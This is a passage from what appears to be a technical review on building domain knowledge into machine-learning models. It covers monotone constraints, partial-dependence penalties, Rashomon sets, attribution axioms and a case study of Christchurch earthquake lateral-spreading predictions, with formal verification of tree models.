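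The corner targets did not harm the predictions. One of them seemed to help slightly, which Talies and colleagues attribute to it steering the networks away from the measurement errors along the crack. The stress targets improved the predictions further, so the physics helped beyond steering the networks away from those errors. Each network's results are from the point in training where its prediction loss was lowest, so all the losses are somewhat optimistic.

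The faithfulness scores show that, on real measurements, training can move explanations toward a target without making them more faithful. Training moved the attribution maps toward the corners, though less completely than toward the stress regions, and the networks still found crack tips as well as before. They can hardly have been using the corners to find them, and their explanations became less faithful. With the stress targets, the explanations became more faithful, presumably because the stress field shows where the tip is, so a network can match the target by using that evidence.

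The results in the last column, reliability, are less favorable to the physics-based targets. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected patch as the crack tip. It doesn't measure whether the patch is in the right place, because nobody had labeled these images. The all-or-nothing target raised reliability from 0.86 to 0.94, but the fading target lowered it to 0.67, with large differences between networks. Both targets come from the same stress formula, and the fading one had given the most faithful explanations.

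## Limiting the direction and shape of a feature's effect

A penalty on explanations can improve the explanations without changing what the network relies on. The methods in this section instead restrict the function the model computes, so an explanation changes only when the model does. The simplest restriction is a monotone constraint, which requires that the output never fall, or never rise, as a given feature increases. For example, a bank could require that predicted risk never fall when a customer misses another payment and everything else stays the same.

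### How a boosted tree obeys a direction

Users of boosted trees set such rules with one number per feature. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, 1 means the output may only rise as the feature increases, −1 means it may only fall, and 0 means there is no constraint. XGBoost applies the rules as it builds each tree.

Suppose the program is considering a split between customers with at most one missed payment and customers with more. It calculates the value each group would get, and rejects the split if the group with more missed payments would get the lower value. If the first group would get 0.3 and the second 0.6, the split passes. But if the program then splits the first group by card use, customers in it with high card use might get 0.8. Such a customer could then lower her predicted risk to 0.6 by missing more payments.

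To prevent this, each split also sets bounds for everything below it. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, uses the midpoint between the two groups' values, here 0.45. Later values in the first group can't exceed 0.45, and later values in the second can't fall below it. Each tree's output then never falls as missed payments increase, so neither does the sum of the trees. This holds for every possible input, including combinations that no customer has had.

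The midpoint rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the program splits the second group by card use too, into 0.5 for low card use and 0.8 for high. A customer with few missed payments and high card use could have any value up to 0.8 without breaking the constraint, but the midpoint rule still limits her to 0.45. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020) proposes looser bounds, including a slower method that compares only the groups to which the constraint applies and would allow her 0.8. A constrained tree can therefore lose accuracy because of the algorithm as well as the constraint. XGBoost's faster training methods can also reduce accuracy, according to its documentation, because they consider only a limited number of split points. If the constraint rules them all out, the tree stops growing too early.

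The constraint also removes real irregularities along with noise. The example in scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* uses artificial data in which the target generally rises with a feature but varies around that trend, both randomly and non-randomly. The constrained model follows the trend but fits neither kind of variation.

### A penalty for leaving the trend

Neural networks have no splits to reject. One way to give them the same guarantee is to forbid negative weights, but this limits the design of the network. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, instead add a penalty to the loss of an ordinary network. For each batch of training cases, they fit a straight line with slope $a$ to the network's predictions $\hat f$ as a function of the feature $x$. They then sort the cases by prediction and compute

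$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\max\bigl\{0,\;a\,(x_{i+1}-x_i)-(\hat f_{i+1}-\hat f_i)\bigr\}^2$$

The penalty grows whenever the prediction rises by less than the line does between neighboring cases. The trouble is that the line comes from the network's own predictions, and nothing in the procedure requires it to slope upward. Consider three cases with $x=0$, 1 and 2, where an expert expects the output to rise:

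| Predictions | Slope of the fitted line | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 1, 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

The method's penalty depends more on whether a network's curve is straight than on its direction. The first network matches what the expert expects, but the method penalizes it because its curve is not straight. The second gets no penalty, even though it does the opposite of what the expert expects.

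Salim and colleagues tested the penalty on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago, using four networks and five features that should increase the number of trips. For 19 of the 20 combinations of network and feature, the best of five penalty weights lowered the mean squared error, by up to 36 percent. But picking the best of five results favors the penalty, and the error varied erratically with the weight. One network had an error of 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. Swings that large suggest that much of the improvement is due to chance. The result tables report only prediction errors, so they do not show whether the networks became monotone.

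### Fixing the average curve

Sometimes an expert knows the shape of an effect as well as its direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use this kind of knowledge. The partial dependence of a model on a feature is its average prediction when that feature has the same value $v$ in every case and the other features keep their own values:

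$$PD(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f\bigl(v,\,x^{(i)}_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

Model A's score is 10 + 10 × missed payments + 0.25 × card use. The average customer has missed one payment, so the partial dependence on card use is the line $20+0.25v$.

In one experiment, Claes and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete, which rises roughly with the logarithm of its age. They wrote this knowledge as a curve, $h(v)=\phi_0\ln v+\phi_1$, and left the two constants for training to determine. The loss is

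$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{MSE}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(PD(v_j)-h(v_j)\bigr)^2$$

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error. Training alternates between adjusting the network and refitting the constants to the network's current partial dependence.

The choice of the $M$ points $v_j$ matters a great deal. They can be the ages in the training data, or evenly spaced ages over a range that the expert chooses. When Claes and colleagues trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on 706 older samples, ordinary training gave poor predictions. Applying the penalty at the ages in the training data helped little and sometimes did harm. With evenly spaced ages, the networks were almost as accurate as networks that had seen concrete of all ages. An experiment on the acidity of lakes and rivers had a similar result. The training data contain no information about the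 older concrete, so the improvement depends on the expert being right about the curve. Further tests suggest that a roughly correct curve is good enough.

The penalty controls only the feature's average effect. Suppose strength should rise by one unit for each unit of log age. If a network predicts that half of the mixes gain four units and the other half lose two, its partial dependence is exactly right, even though it wrongly predicts that half of the mixes weaken with age. Claes and colleagues suggest applying the penalty to each individual case's curve, which would penalize this error, but they have not tried it.

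The methods differ in how much they promise:

| Method | What it controls | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on tree splits | Direction, with other features fixed | Exactly, for every input |
| DIM | Closeness to a fitted line | Approximately, in the training batches |
| Partial dependence at the data points | Average curve | Approximately, within the range of the data |
| Partial dependence at evenly spaced points | Average curve | Approximately, over the chosen range |

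### When a constraint is free

If the Rashomon set already contains a model that obeys a constraint, imposing the constraint need not reduce accuracy by more than the user's tolerance. The expert's knowledge then only narrows the choice among models that are equally good by the user's own standard. If the set contains no such model, imposing the constraint must reduce accuracy by more than that tolerance.

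*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that accurate models that satisfy such constraints are often available, because noise in the data tends to make the Rashomon set large. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's original article, recommends well-motivated constraints over simply averaging the good models. An average can behave worse than its best member under unusual conditions, and averaging doesn't settle what the model should do.

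Researchers can also train many models first and choose among them afterwards. *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (Li, Wang and Barnard, 2024) proposes sampling a range of accurate models, then using an optimization algorithm to find the one that best matches scientists' expectations. This works for expectations that are hard to build into training, such as a ranking of features. The paper motivates the idea with a neural network and two tree ensembles that model the surface of metal nanoparticles. All three explained 74 or 75 percent of the variation, but the neural network ranked the features quite differently from the tree ensembles.

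Li and colleagues do not test the proposal, which has two difficulties. First, a search can miss compliant models. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) explains that researchers usually explore the set by sampling around a reference model, which yields only part of it. Some simple models, such as small decision trees, can be enumerated completely. Second, experts expect different features to matter. In Li and colleagues' example, an experimental scientist expects the features she can control in the laboratory to matter, while a computational scientist expects structural features to. A large enough Rashomon set could give each of them an accurate model that matches their expectations.

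### An upper limit on the cost

When a constraint turns out to be cheap, it is tempting to conclude that the expert was right. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, shows why this does not follow. Let $R$ be the lowest error that any model of a given family can reach. The theorem is

$$0\le R_{\text{constrained}}-R_{\text{free}}\le R_{\text{without the features}}-R_{\text{free}}$$

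If a model ignores a feature, its prediction doesn't change as the feature rises, so it satisfies a constraint that the prediction must never fall. The models that obey the constraint therefore include every model that ignores the constrained features. The best model in a larger collection can't be worse than the best in a smaller one it contains, so the constraint never reduces accuracy more than dropping the features would.

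Suppose the default rate is 30 percent among young borrowers, 10 percent among the middle-aged and 30 percent among the old, with equal numbers in each group. If the predicted rate may only rise with age, the best predictions are 20, 20 and 30 percent, which adds 67 to the mean squared error (in squared percentage points). If it may only fall with age, the increase is also 67. A model that ignores age predicts 23 percent for everyone, which adds 89. Both constraints are wrong, and they contradict each other, but a model with either one is more accurate than a model without age.

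If other features can replace the constrained one, the limit is close to zero and even a wrong constraint reduces accuracy very little. Among the bank's past customers, card use is always 20 percent plus 20 points for each missed payment. The score 20 + 20 × missed payments − 0.25 × card use therefore equals Model A's score for all of them. The bank could require risk to *fall* as card use rises without losing any accuracy on its records.

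Kriuk measured the effect on 26,681 fires, which a model had to classify as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. The constraints fixed the direction of four weather features: temperature, humidity, wind and rain. The directions came from the average effects in each set of training data, and did not always match the textbook ones. The costs below are losses in macro-F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that gives each class equal weight:

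| Other features | Cost of the constraints | Cost of dropping the weather |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| None | 0.347 | about 0.42 |

The same constraints appeared to reduce performance seven times as much without the coordinates, because a fire's location reveals much about the local weather. In the second row, they removed 82 percent of the weather data's predictive value, which Kriuk would count as evidence against the assumed directions. The loss may have occurred because the classes are types of fire, not measurements of severity.

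Enforcing a rule can also reduce performance only slightly even when the unconstrained model often violated it. In Kriuk's unconstrained models, weather features with a noticeable effect went against the textbook direction in about 48 percent of cases, yet enforcing those directions reduced performance by at most 0.055.

The theorem compares the best possible models, and training doesn't always find them. In Kriuk's experiments, models that should have been at least as good as others were sometimes worse, by up to 0.022, so differences smaller than that mean little. All the runs used one random seed, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The theorem also fails for constraints that a model can't satisfy by ignoring the feature. For example, if an expert fixes both constants in the concrete curve, a network that ignores age breaks the rule, and a badly wrong curve could make predictions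 worse than having no age data.

### What clinicians' knowledge changed

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested monotone constraints on records of 85,432 men treated with surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later, as 75 percent were. The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. After discussing the majority answers with their main clinical collaborator, they settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower survival. These included age, other illnesses, several measures of the cancer's stage and the level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker of the disease.

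An unconstrained XGBoost model trained on about 68,000 patients broke these rules. Its predicted survival moved up and down as tumor stage or PSA increased, even at values with plenty of patients. With the constraints, predicted survival only fell. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, was 0.77 for both models.

The researchers then trained 300 pairs of models at each of 18 sample sizes. The constraints improved accuracy in samples of 100 or 200 patients and did not affect it in larger samples. As the sample grew, the two kinds of model became more alike in their predictions and SHAP values, but the differences leveled off without disappearing. The unconstrained models did not learn the clinicians' rules even with more data.

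Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints to test whether any constraints would have been equally harmless, and accuracy fell at every sample size. Given this result and Kriuk's theorem, dropping the nine features should lower accuracy at least as much as reversing their constraints, so the other 14 features can't fully replace them. The clinicians' directions therefore didn't lower accuracy even though they constrained features that mattered, which supports the directions as a group. It doesn't support each direction separately, since a mistake about a minor feature would barely change accuracy.

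A final experiment tested whether clinicians could recognize the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients, with two SHAP charts per patient, one from each model, showing the five most important features. They chose the constrained model 47.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The odds of choosing it rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the SHAP values, which the researchers interpret as a sign that clinicians can tell the models apart when the difference is large. This evidence is weak, because with an average below half, an upward trend means that clinicians tended to choose the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. The charts may also have been unsuited to the task, because a chart for one patient doesn't show whether the prediction would move the wrong way at a higher tumor stage.

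### Explanations of a monotone model

Even when a model obeys a rule, its explanation may appear to break it. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, compared two attribution methods. Baseline Shapley is a version of SHAP that sets missing features to fixed reference values, here zero. The other method was integrated gradients, the path-averaged gradient from the PEAR experiments, multiplied by the feature's distance from its reference value. Chen checked whether they preserve these properties of a rising model:

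| Property | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a feature never lowers its own attribution | Yes | No |
| A feature above its reference value never gets a negative attribution | Yes | Yes |
| If one feature matters more whenever two are equal, it gets at least as much credit when they are equal | Yes | Yes |
| If one feature always matters more per unit, it gets at least as much credit per unit | No | Yes |

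The first property is an older requirement, and Chen proposed the other three as axioms. Integrated gradients violates the first property on the function $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$. With $x_2=1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the attribution of $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.19.

Baseline Shapley's failure matters more for lending. Let $x_1$ be the number of payments more than two months late, let $x_2$ be the number one to two months late, and let the risk be $\ln(1+10x_1+9x_2)$. An extra payment of the first kind always adds more risk. For a borrower with four of the first kind and one of the second, the attributions are:

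| Method | Four very late payments | Per payment | One less late payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.7 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.7 |

The borrower could wrongly conclude from baseline Shapley that very late payments are the less serious kind. The arithmetic is correct, but the curve flattens as payments add up. The single payment of the other kind gets credit for the steep early part, while the four very late payments share a total that includes the flatter part. In the model, one more very late payment would raise the risk from 3.91 to 4.09, and one more of the other kind would raise it to 4.08.

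Explanations can also fail to reveal that a model violates the expected direction of an effect. Chen trained an unconstrained neural network on real credit records and found a borrower whose predicted chance of default fell by 0.015 when she had one more late payment. Both methods still gave late payments of that kind a positive attribution, and the baseline Shapley attribution rose with the additional late payment. A constrained model was about as accurate, and Chen recommends starting with one.

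Monotonicity also makes it easier to compute another kind of explanation, the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives an algorithm that works for any monotone model. In a rising model, checking the other features' extreme values is enough. Under Model A, four missed payments give a score of 50 even with an unused card, and higher card use can only add to it, so four missed payments guarantee a refusal.

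### What a direction leaves open

In Models A and B, the risk score rises with missed payments and with card use. The same is true in Model C, which adds 30 points only when both are high. All three models satisfy the same two direction constraints and lead to the same applicant being refused, yet missed payments account for more of the score in Model A, card use accounts for more in Model B, and the two account for equal shares in Model C. Direction constraints do not determine the size of a feature's effect or how it depends on other features, and the order of the reasons depends on both. An expert who knew how steeply risk should rise with card use could choose between A and B, but few experts know that.

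A correct direction doesn't make a feature a cause either. Calls from debt collectors and a high PSA level would both pass an expert's check on direction, though neither causes the outcome.

An expert can be right about causes and still make the model worse. Eating carbohydrates does not protect anyone from diabetes, so a doctor might forbid a model to lower its estimated chance of diabetes as carbohydrates rise. But an accurate model had to do this in the earlier breakfast example. In the simpler suppressor example, forbidding the output to fall as $x_2$ rises would exclude the perfect model, $x_1-x_2$. If the disturbance is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, no model that satisfies this constraint can classify more than two thirds of the cases correctly, which is no better than the best model without $x_2$. Vallon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking clinicians about the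 effect of each feature with the others held fixed. This is the effect that a monotone constraint restricts, but it is harder to judge than whether something is good or bad for a patient.

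## A worked case from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake

Several studies of one earthquake combine these methods, using expert knowledge from physics. When the earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand, on 22 February 2011, the shaking made wet, sandy soil along the Avon River behave like a dense liquid, which engineers call liquefaction. Near a riverbank, liquefied ground can slide sideways toward the water and break pipes, roads and foundations. The models had to predict where this movement, called lateral spreading, happened.

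Durante and Rathje (2021) compiled the data in *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading*. The labels come from images taken before and after the earthquake. A site counts as having spread if the ground moved more than 0.3 meters, because the method can't distinguish smaller movements from none. Two papers from 2026 use a version with 7,291 sites, of which 3,055 spread. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be right for 58 percent of them.

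The features are groundwater depth, distance to the river, slope and peak ground acceleration, which is the strongest shaking at the site, measured in multiples of gravity (g). Some models also use elevation. Engineers expect the risk to rise with stronger shaking and to fall with deeper groundwater and greater distance from the river. The models in the two 2026 papers use no soil data.

### Stronger shaking, lower predicted risk

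Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained XGBoost on 6,505 sites and reached 84 percent accuracy. According to SHAP, shaking was the most important feature, but it often worked in the wrong direction. At one site, strong shaking of 0.532 g lowered the score by 2.05. At another, weaker shaking of 0.376 g raised it by 1.29. (The score is in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50 percent and 1 means 73 percent.)

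The model had learned this from the records. Of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g, 83 percent had not spread. Many of the strongly shaken sites lay on higher ground, far from the river. The model also predicted a high risk at sites with moderate shaking (0.43 to 0.47 g) and an elevation above 3 meters. The images showed spreading at 77 percent of these sites, but inspectors on the ground had recorded "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement". Some of the labels may therefore be wrong.

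Rathje and Durante (2020) had earlier left shaking out of their model in *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement* because it varied so little across the area that it could produce misleading results. Their random forest used only groundwater depth, river distance and slope, and reached 88 percent accuracy on a smaller set of 1,702 sites.

### Editing a model's curves

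Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, tried to correct such errors by hand. They used an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that adds up one learned curve per feature and a map for each of several pairs of features:

$$s=s_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}h_{jk}(x_j,x_k),\qquad P(\text{spreading})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

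Here $s_0$ is a constant, $g_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $h_{jk}$ is the map for features $j$ and $k$. Training cycles through the features, building the curves from thousands of very small boosted trees that each use a single feature. Because each groundwater tree depends only on groundwater, the groundwater trees add up to a single curve. The maps come from trees that use two features. This EBM used five features, including elevation, so it had five curves and ten maps. An engineer can read from them exactly how much each groundwater depth adds to the score, and can change that amount. The EBM was right for 80 percent of the test sites, compared with 82 percent for a random forest and 84 percent for XGBoost.

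The groundwater curve mostly fell with depth, as engineers expect, but it was negative for groundwater shallower than 0.7 meters, which means that very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted risk. Only 21 training sites were in this range, and only 2 of them had spread. At the overall rate of 42 percent, about 9 would have. If the sites were independent, a count this low would occur by chance about once in 700 samples. But neighboring sites share the same ground, so the 21 may amount to only a few independent cases.

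Hsiao and colleagues suspect a missing feature such as soil type. Clay rarely liquefies however wet it is, so if most of the 21 sites were on clay, the EBM could account for their stability only by giving shallow groundwater a negative score. The map for groundwater and shaking had a similar error. It lowered the score by 0.7 where groundwater was shallower than 1.2 meters and shaking exceeded 0.51 g. Of the 35 training sites with that combination, 2 had spread.

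The researchers edited the curves for groundwater, shaking and river distance. For the first two, they selected the points they trusted and fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

$$f(x)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}+d$$

Such a curve only rises or only falls, and it levels off at both ends. For groundwater, they left out points below 0.7 meters and between 1.0 and 1.5 meters. For river distance, they drew a step by hand, reasoning that a riverbank is either close enough to let the ground move or too far away to matter.

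They then edited the three maps that combine these features. For each pair, they added the two new curves and scaled the sum to the map's original range. Wherever the original map differed from this sum by more than 40 percent of the range, they replaced the original value. They left slope alone because it had little influence, and elevation because its effect has no clear physical direction.

The procedure has two weaknesses. A replaced part of a map repeats effects that the two curves already include, so the model counts them twice. The map for elevation and shaking, the most influential part of the original EBM, also stayed unchanged. The edited model's risk is therefore not guaranteed to rise with shaking at every site.

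### Before and after the edit

The edit lowered test accuracy from 79.9 to 75.0 percent. False alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 percent of all test sites, while missed cases barely changed, from 13.2 to 12.8 percent. The edited EBM was also worse at ranking sites by risk, with its AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.80. The edit therefore did more than make the model more cautious, which an engineer might have accepted despite the extra false alarms.

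Hsiao and colleagues compared SHAP plots for four models. In the random forest, XGBoost and the original EBM, strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. These three models agreed because they had learned from the same records, so their agreement is not independent evidence about earthquakes. In the edited EBM, the SHAP values for shaking rose as shaking increased. This plot is more plausible, and it reflects a real change in the model. But the researchers had chosen the shape of the shaking curve, so finding that shape in the explanation doesn't confirm that it is right.

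Test site 2639 was 90 meters from the river and had shaking of 0.52 g, yet the ground did not spread. The original EBM predicted this correctly, mainly because its map for river distance and shaking lowered the score by 3.7. In the edited EBM, the same map raised the score by 3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the edited model's reasoning, because strong shaking close to the river should increase the risk. They suspect that soil kept the site stable, in which case neither model's explanation includes the real cause.

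### Checking a rule on every possible input

A plot shows a model's behavior only at the sites in the plot. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, instead checked models against rules that should hold for every possible input. The models used four features, without elevation, and the rules were:

- **Deep groundwater:** the model never predicts spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 meters.
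- **Shaking:** if shaking increases and nothing else changes, the score never falls.
- **Distance:** the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 kilometers from the river with shaking below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is under 0.1 percent.

An exhaustive check is possible because a tree gives the same output for every input that falls between the same thresholds. Kumar illustrates this with a model of two trees that predicts spreading if their sum is above zero. When groundwater is deeper than 2.5 meters, the first tree gives −0.1 for shaking below 0.42 g and 0.05 otherwise. The second gives 0.2 within 1 kilometer of the river and −0.3 beyond it. For groundwater deeper than 5 meters, there are only four cases:

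| Shaking | River distance | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.42 g | Under 1 km | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.42 g or more | Under 1 km | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.42 g | 1 km or more | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.42 g or more | 1 km or more | 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

The model breaks the deep-groundwater rule in the first two cases, for example with groundwater at 5.5 meters, the river 0.5 kilometers away and shaking of 0.45 g. If the second tree gave −0.1 near the river instead of 0.2, all four sums would be negative, which would prove that the model follows the rule for every input, including untested ones.

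Kumar's main model had 100 trees with 2,380 possible outputs between them, which makes far too many combinations to list. He therefore wrote the trees as one logical formula and gave it to a solver, a program that can rule out large groups of combinations at once. The solver either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

The shaking rule is harder to check because it compares two inputs. Checking it directly on a whole model took 480 seconds. But the model must follow the rule if no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, and checking the trees one by one took only 0.6 seconds. This faster check can't show that a model breaks the rule, because other trees may make up for one whose output falls.

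Ordinary testing can miss a violation. Kumar tried 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs on the unconstrained XGBoost model and found no violations of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometers from the river, on almost flat ground, where the model gave spreading a probability of 54 percent. A drawback of pass-or-fail rules is that a narrow miss like this one, in a strip five meters wide, counts as much as a confident error over a large area.

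### Which rules the models broke

Kumar checked five models:

| Model | Deep groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
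| EBM, monotone in all four features | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept | 67.2% |

The monotone XGBoost model had constraints on shaking, groundwater and river distance. Monotone constraints fix only the direction of an effect, so they can't guarantee a prediction of no spreading when groundwater is beyond a particular depth. Even the fully constrained EBM predicted spreading, with a probability of 50.3 percent, at one input with groundwater at 5.003 meters. Its three successes count as only two, because any model that keeps the distance rule also keeps the flat-ground rule.

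The unconstrained XGBoost model was 24 points more accurate than always predicting "no", and the monotone one was 11 points more accurate, so the constraints removed more than half of the gain. Always predicting "no" would satisfy all four rules, so a model can satisfy them and still be useless.

Kumar also trained 33 variants with different settings, and none had more than 80 percent accuracy and kept all four rules. This comparison tested only the shaking rule, on 120 sample profiles in which shaking varied and the other features stayed fixed, but that was enough to exclude every variant above 80 percent accuracy. The unconstrained XGBoost models, with accuracies between 74.0 and 84.2 percent, broke the rule on every profile, and the unconstrained EBMs broke it on 116 of the 120. No constrained variant was more than 70.5 percent accurate.

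Most of the lost accuracy comes from the shaking rule. Constraining shaking alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three features as well lowered it by only 3.3 more. The other rules need no constraints during training, since a programmer can set the model's output to "no" wherever they require it. Kumar mentions this option but does not test it. It should reduce accuracy very little, because these rules apply to few sites. Only four sites in the data meet the conditions of the distance rule, and none of them spread. In the 2024 study, only 117 of 6,505 sites had groundwater deeper than 3.7 meters. Applied to the monotone XGBoost model, these overrides would produce a model that satisfies all four rules with an accuracy of about 69 percent.

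A model with no information about shaking would also satisfy the shaking rule. Kumar doesn't report results for such a model at these sites, so it is unclear whether the constrained models still learn anything useful from shaking.

### The feature that SHAP ranked last

Kumar uses one of the solver's inputs to argue that SHAP can't replace this kind of check. It is an invented site with groundwater at 5.65 meters, where unconstrained XGBoost gives spreading a probability of 91 percent and so clearly breaks the deep-groundwater rule. The SHAP values were:

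| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---:|---:|
| River distance | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Groundwater should have ruled out spreading, but it comes last in the explanation. Kumar expects an engineer to see that the site is close to the river, steep and strongly shaken, and to find the prediction reasonable.

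But the SHAP values may well be right about the model. If the model nearly ignores groundwater at this site, a faithful explanation should give groundwater a small value. The error would then be in the model, and an engineer who knows the rule could spot it by seeing that groundwater at 5.65 meters hardly lowered the predicted risk. SHAP can also give a small value to a feature that matters, as the earlier example with two yes-or-no features showed. Running the model again with other groundwater depths would show whether the model nearly ignores groundwater here or SHAP understates its effect.

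The largest contribution in the table comes from the distance to the river, but the river is 1.21 kilometers away. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models*, a study of four areas along the Avon, found that lateral spreading reached between 100 meters and a little over 600 meters inland. An engineer who read the feature values as well as the bars would have reason to doubt the prediction.

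Kumar's argument holds for finding such inputs. SHAP explains the cases someone chooses to examine, and nobody would have chosen this one, because it isn't in the data. Once the solver has found it, SHAP can help show what went wrong.

### What the lost accuracy consisted of

The two 2026 papers report different losses of accuracy from editing an EBM. Hsiao and colleagues report a loss of 4 to 5 points. Kumar reports about 10 points for the same method, citing a manuscript of the Hsiao paper that was still in preparation. His own figure of 9.6 points comes from applying a constraint during training, on four features instead of five. The edited EBM also kept its original map for elevation and shaking, which may have preserved some of the accuracy that a strict constraint removes.

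Whatever its exact size, the lost accuracy could have come from artifacts that a good model should not contain, or from real information about soil that the models could get only indirectly. The loss is too large to be explained by a pattern confined to regions with little data, which is how Kumar describes the wrong pattern. In his test set of 1,459 sites, 9.6 points is about 140 sites. A pattern learned from noise in a few training sites would not improve predictions for that many new ones, so the constraint must have removed something that held across much of the dataset.

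Unrecorded soil could produce such a pattern even if engineers are right about shaking. Suppose the strongly shaken sites are mostly on clay:

| | Shaking of 0.45 g | Shaking of 0.53 g |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of sites on sand | 90% | 20% |
| Risk on sand | 50% | 60% |
| Risk on clay | 2% | 5% |
| Risk over all sites | 45% | 16% |

Stronger shaking raises the risk on both soils. But a model without soil type as a feature predicts best if its predicted risk falls from 45 to 16 percent as shaking increases, because strong shaking is a proxy for clay. The physical rule holds when everything else is fixed, but the model can hold fixed only the features it has.

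Independent evidence indicates that soil mattered in Christchurch. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* found that the worst spreading occurred where the liquefiable soil was thicker and more continuous, and that geological boundaries sometimes limited how far the spreading reached.

Attempts to add soil data have had mixed results. The data come from cone penetration tests, in which engineers push a probe into the ground and record the resistance. In their 2024 study, Hsiao and colleagues added four summary figures from these tests to XGBoost. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.8 percent, then rose to 85.5 percent after they dropped the three least important features. Strong shaking still lowered the predicted risk. The four figures may have been too crude to describe the soil well. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading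 Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used a neural network to compress each full soil profile into 20 numbers. Accuracy rose from 79 to 83 percent, or about 20 more correct answers among 505 test sites. The most useful of the 20 numbers reflected whether the soil between 1 and 3 meters down was sand or clay.

Some of the lost accuracy was still probably an artifact of wrong labels. At the moderately shaken sites where the images showed sideways movement but inspectors saw none, the images may have been wrong. If the test labels contain such errors, a model that reproduces them scores higher than one that gets those sites right. But the disputed labels can't explain why so few strongly shaken sites spread sideways. Soil and location seem likelier reasons.

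The most direct test would be to train constrained and unconstrained models with detailed soil data. None of these studies trained a constrained model with soil data. If the constrained model recovered most of the lost accuracy, the discarded pattern was a substitute for soil. If a large gap remained, other missing features or faulty labels would become more likely explanations. Checking the disputed sites against the inspectors' records would give a separate estimate of how much accuracy came from faulty labels.

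The discarded pattern may not be useful elsewhere. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, warns that soil measurements are typically correlated over 50 to 100 meters. If test sites lie that close to training sites, a model can score well by learning patterns specific to that area. He recommends keeping whole areas out of training, which neither 2026 paper reports doing. If the unconstrained models lost their lead in areas excluded from training, their advantage would be local. They might still be better for filling gaps in the map of this earthquake, but not for predicting damage in another city.

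Data from another earthquake in the same city would test the shaking rule, because the soil stays the same while the shaking changes. In *Earthquake-Induced Liquefaction Manifestation Multiclass Prediction Utilizing Random Forests*, Cheng, Busch and Ziotopoulou used records from the same test locations in the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010, 2011 and 2016, including whether lateral spreading occurred. They trained and tested one model on all three earthquakes together. Training on two and predicting the third would show whether a model that treated strong shaking as a sign of stable ground still predicted better than one consistent with the physics.

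## Building expert concepts and causal graphs into models and explainers

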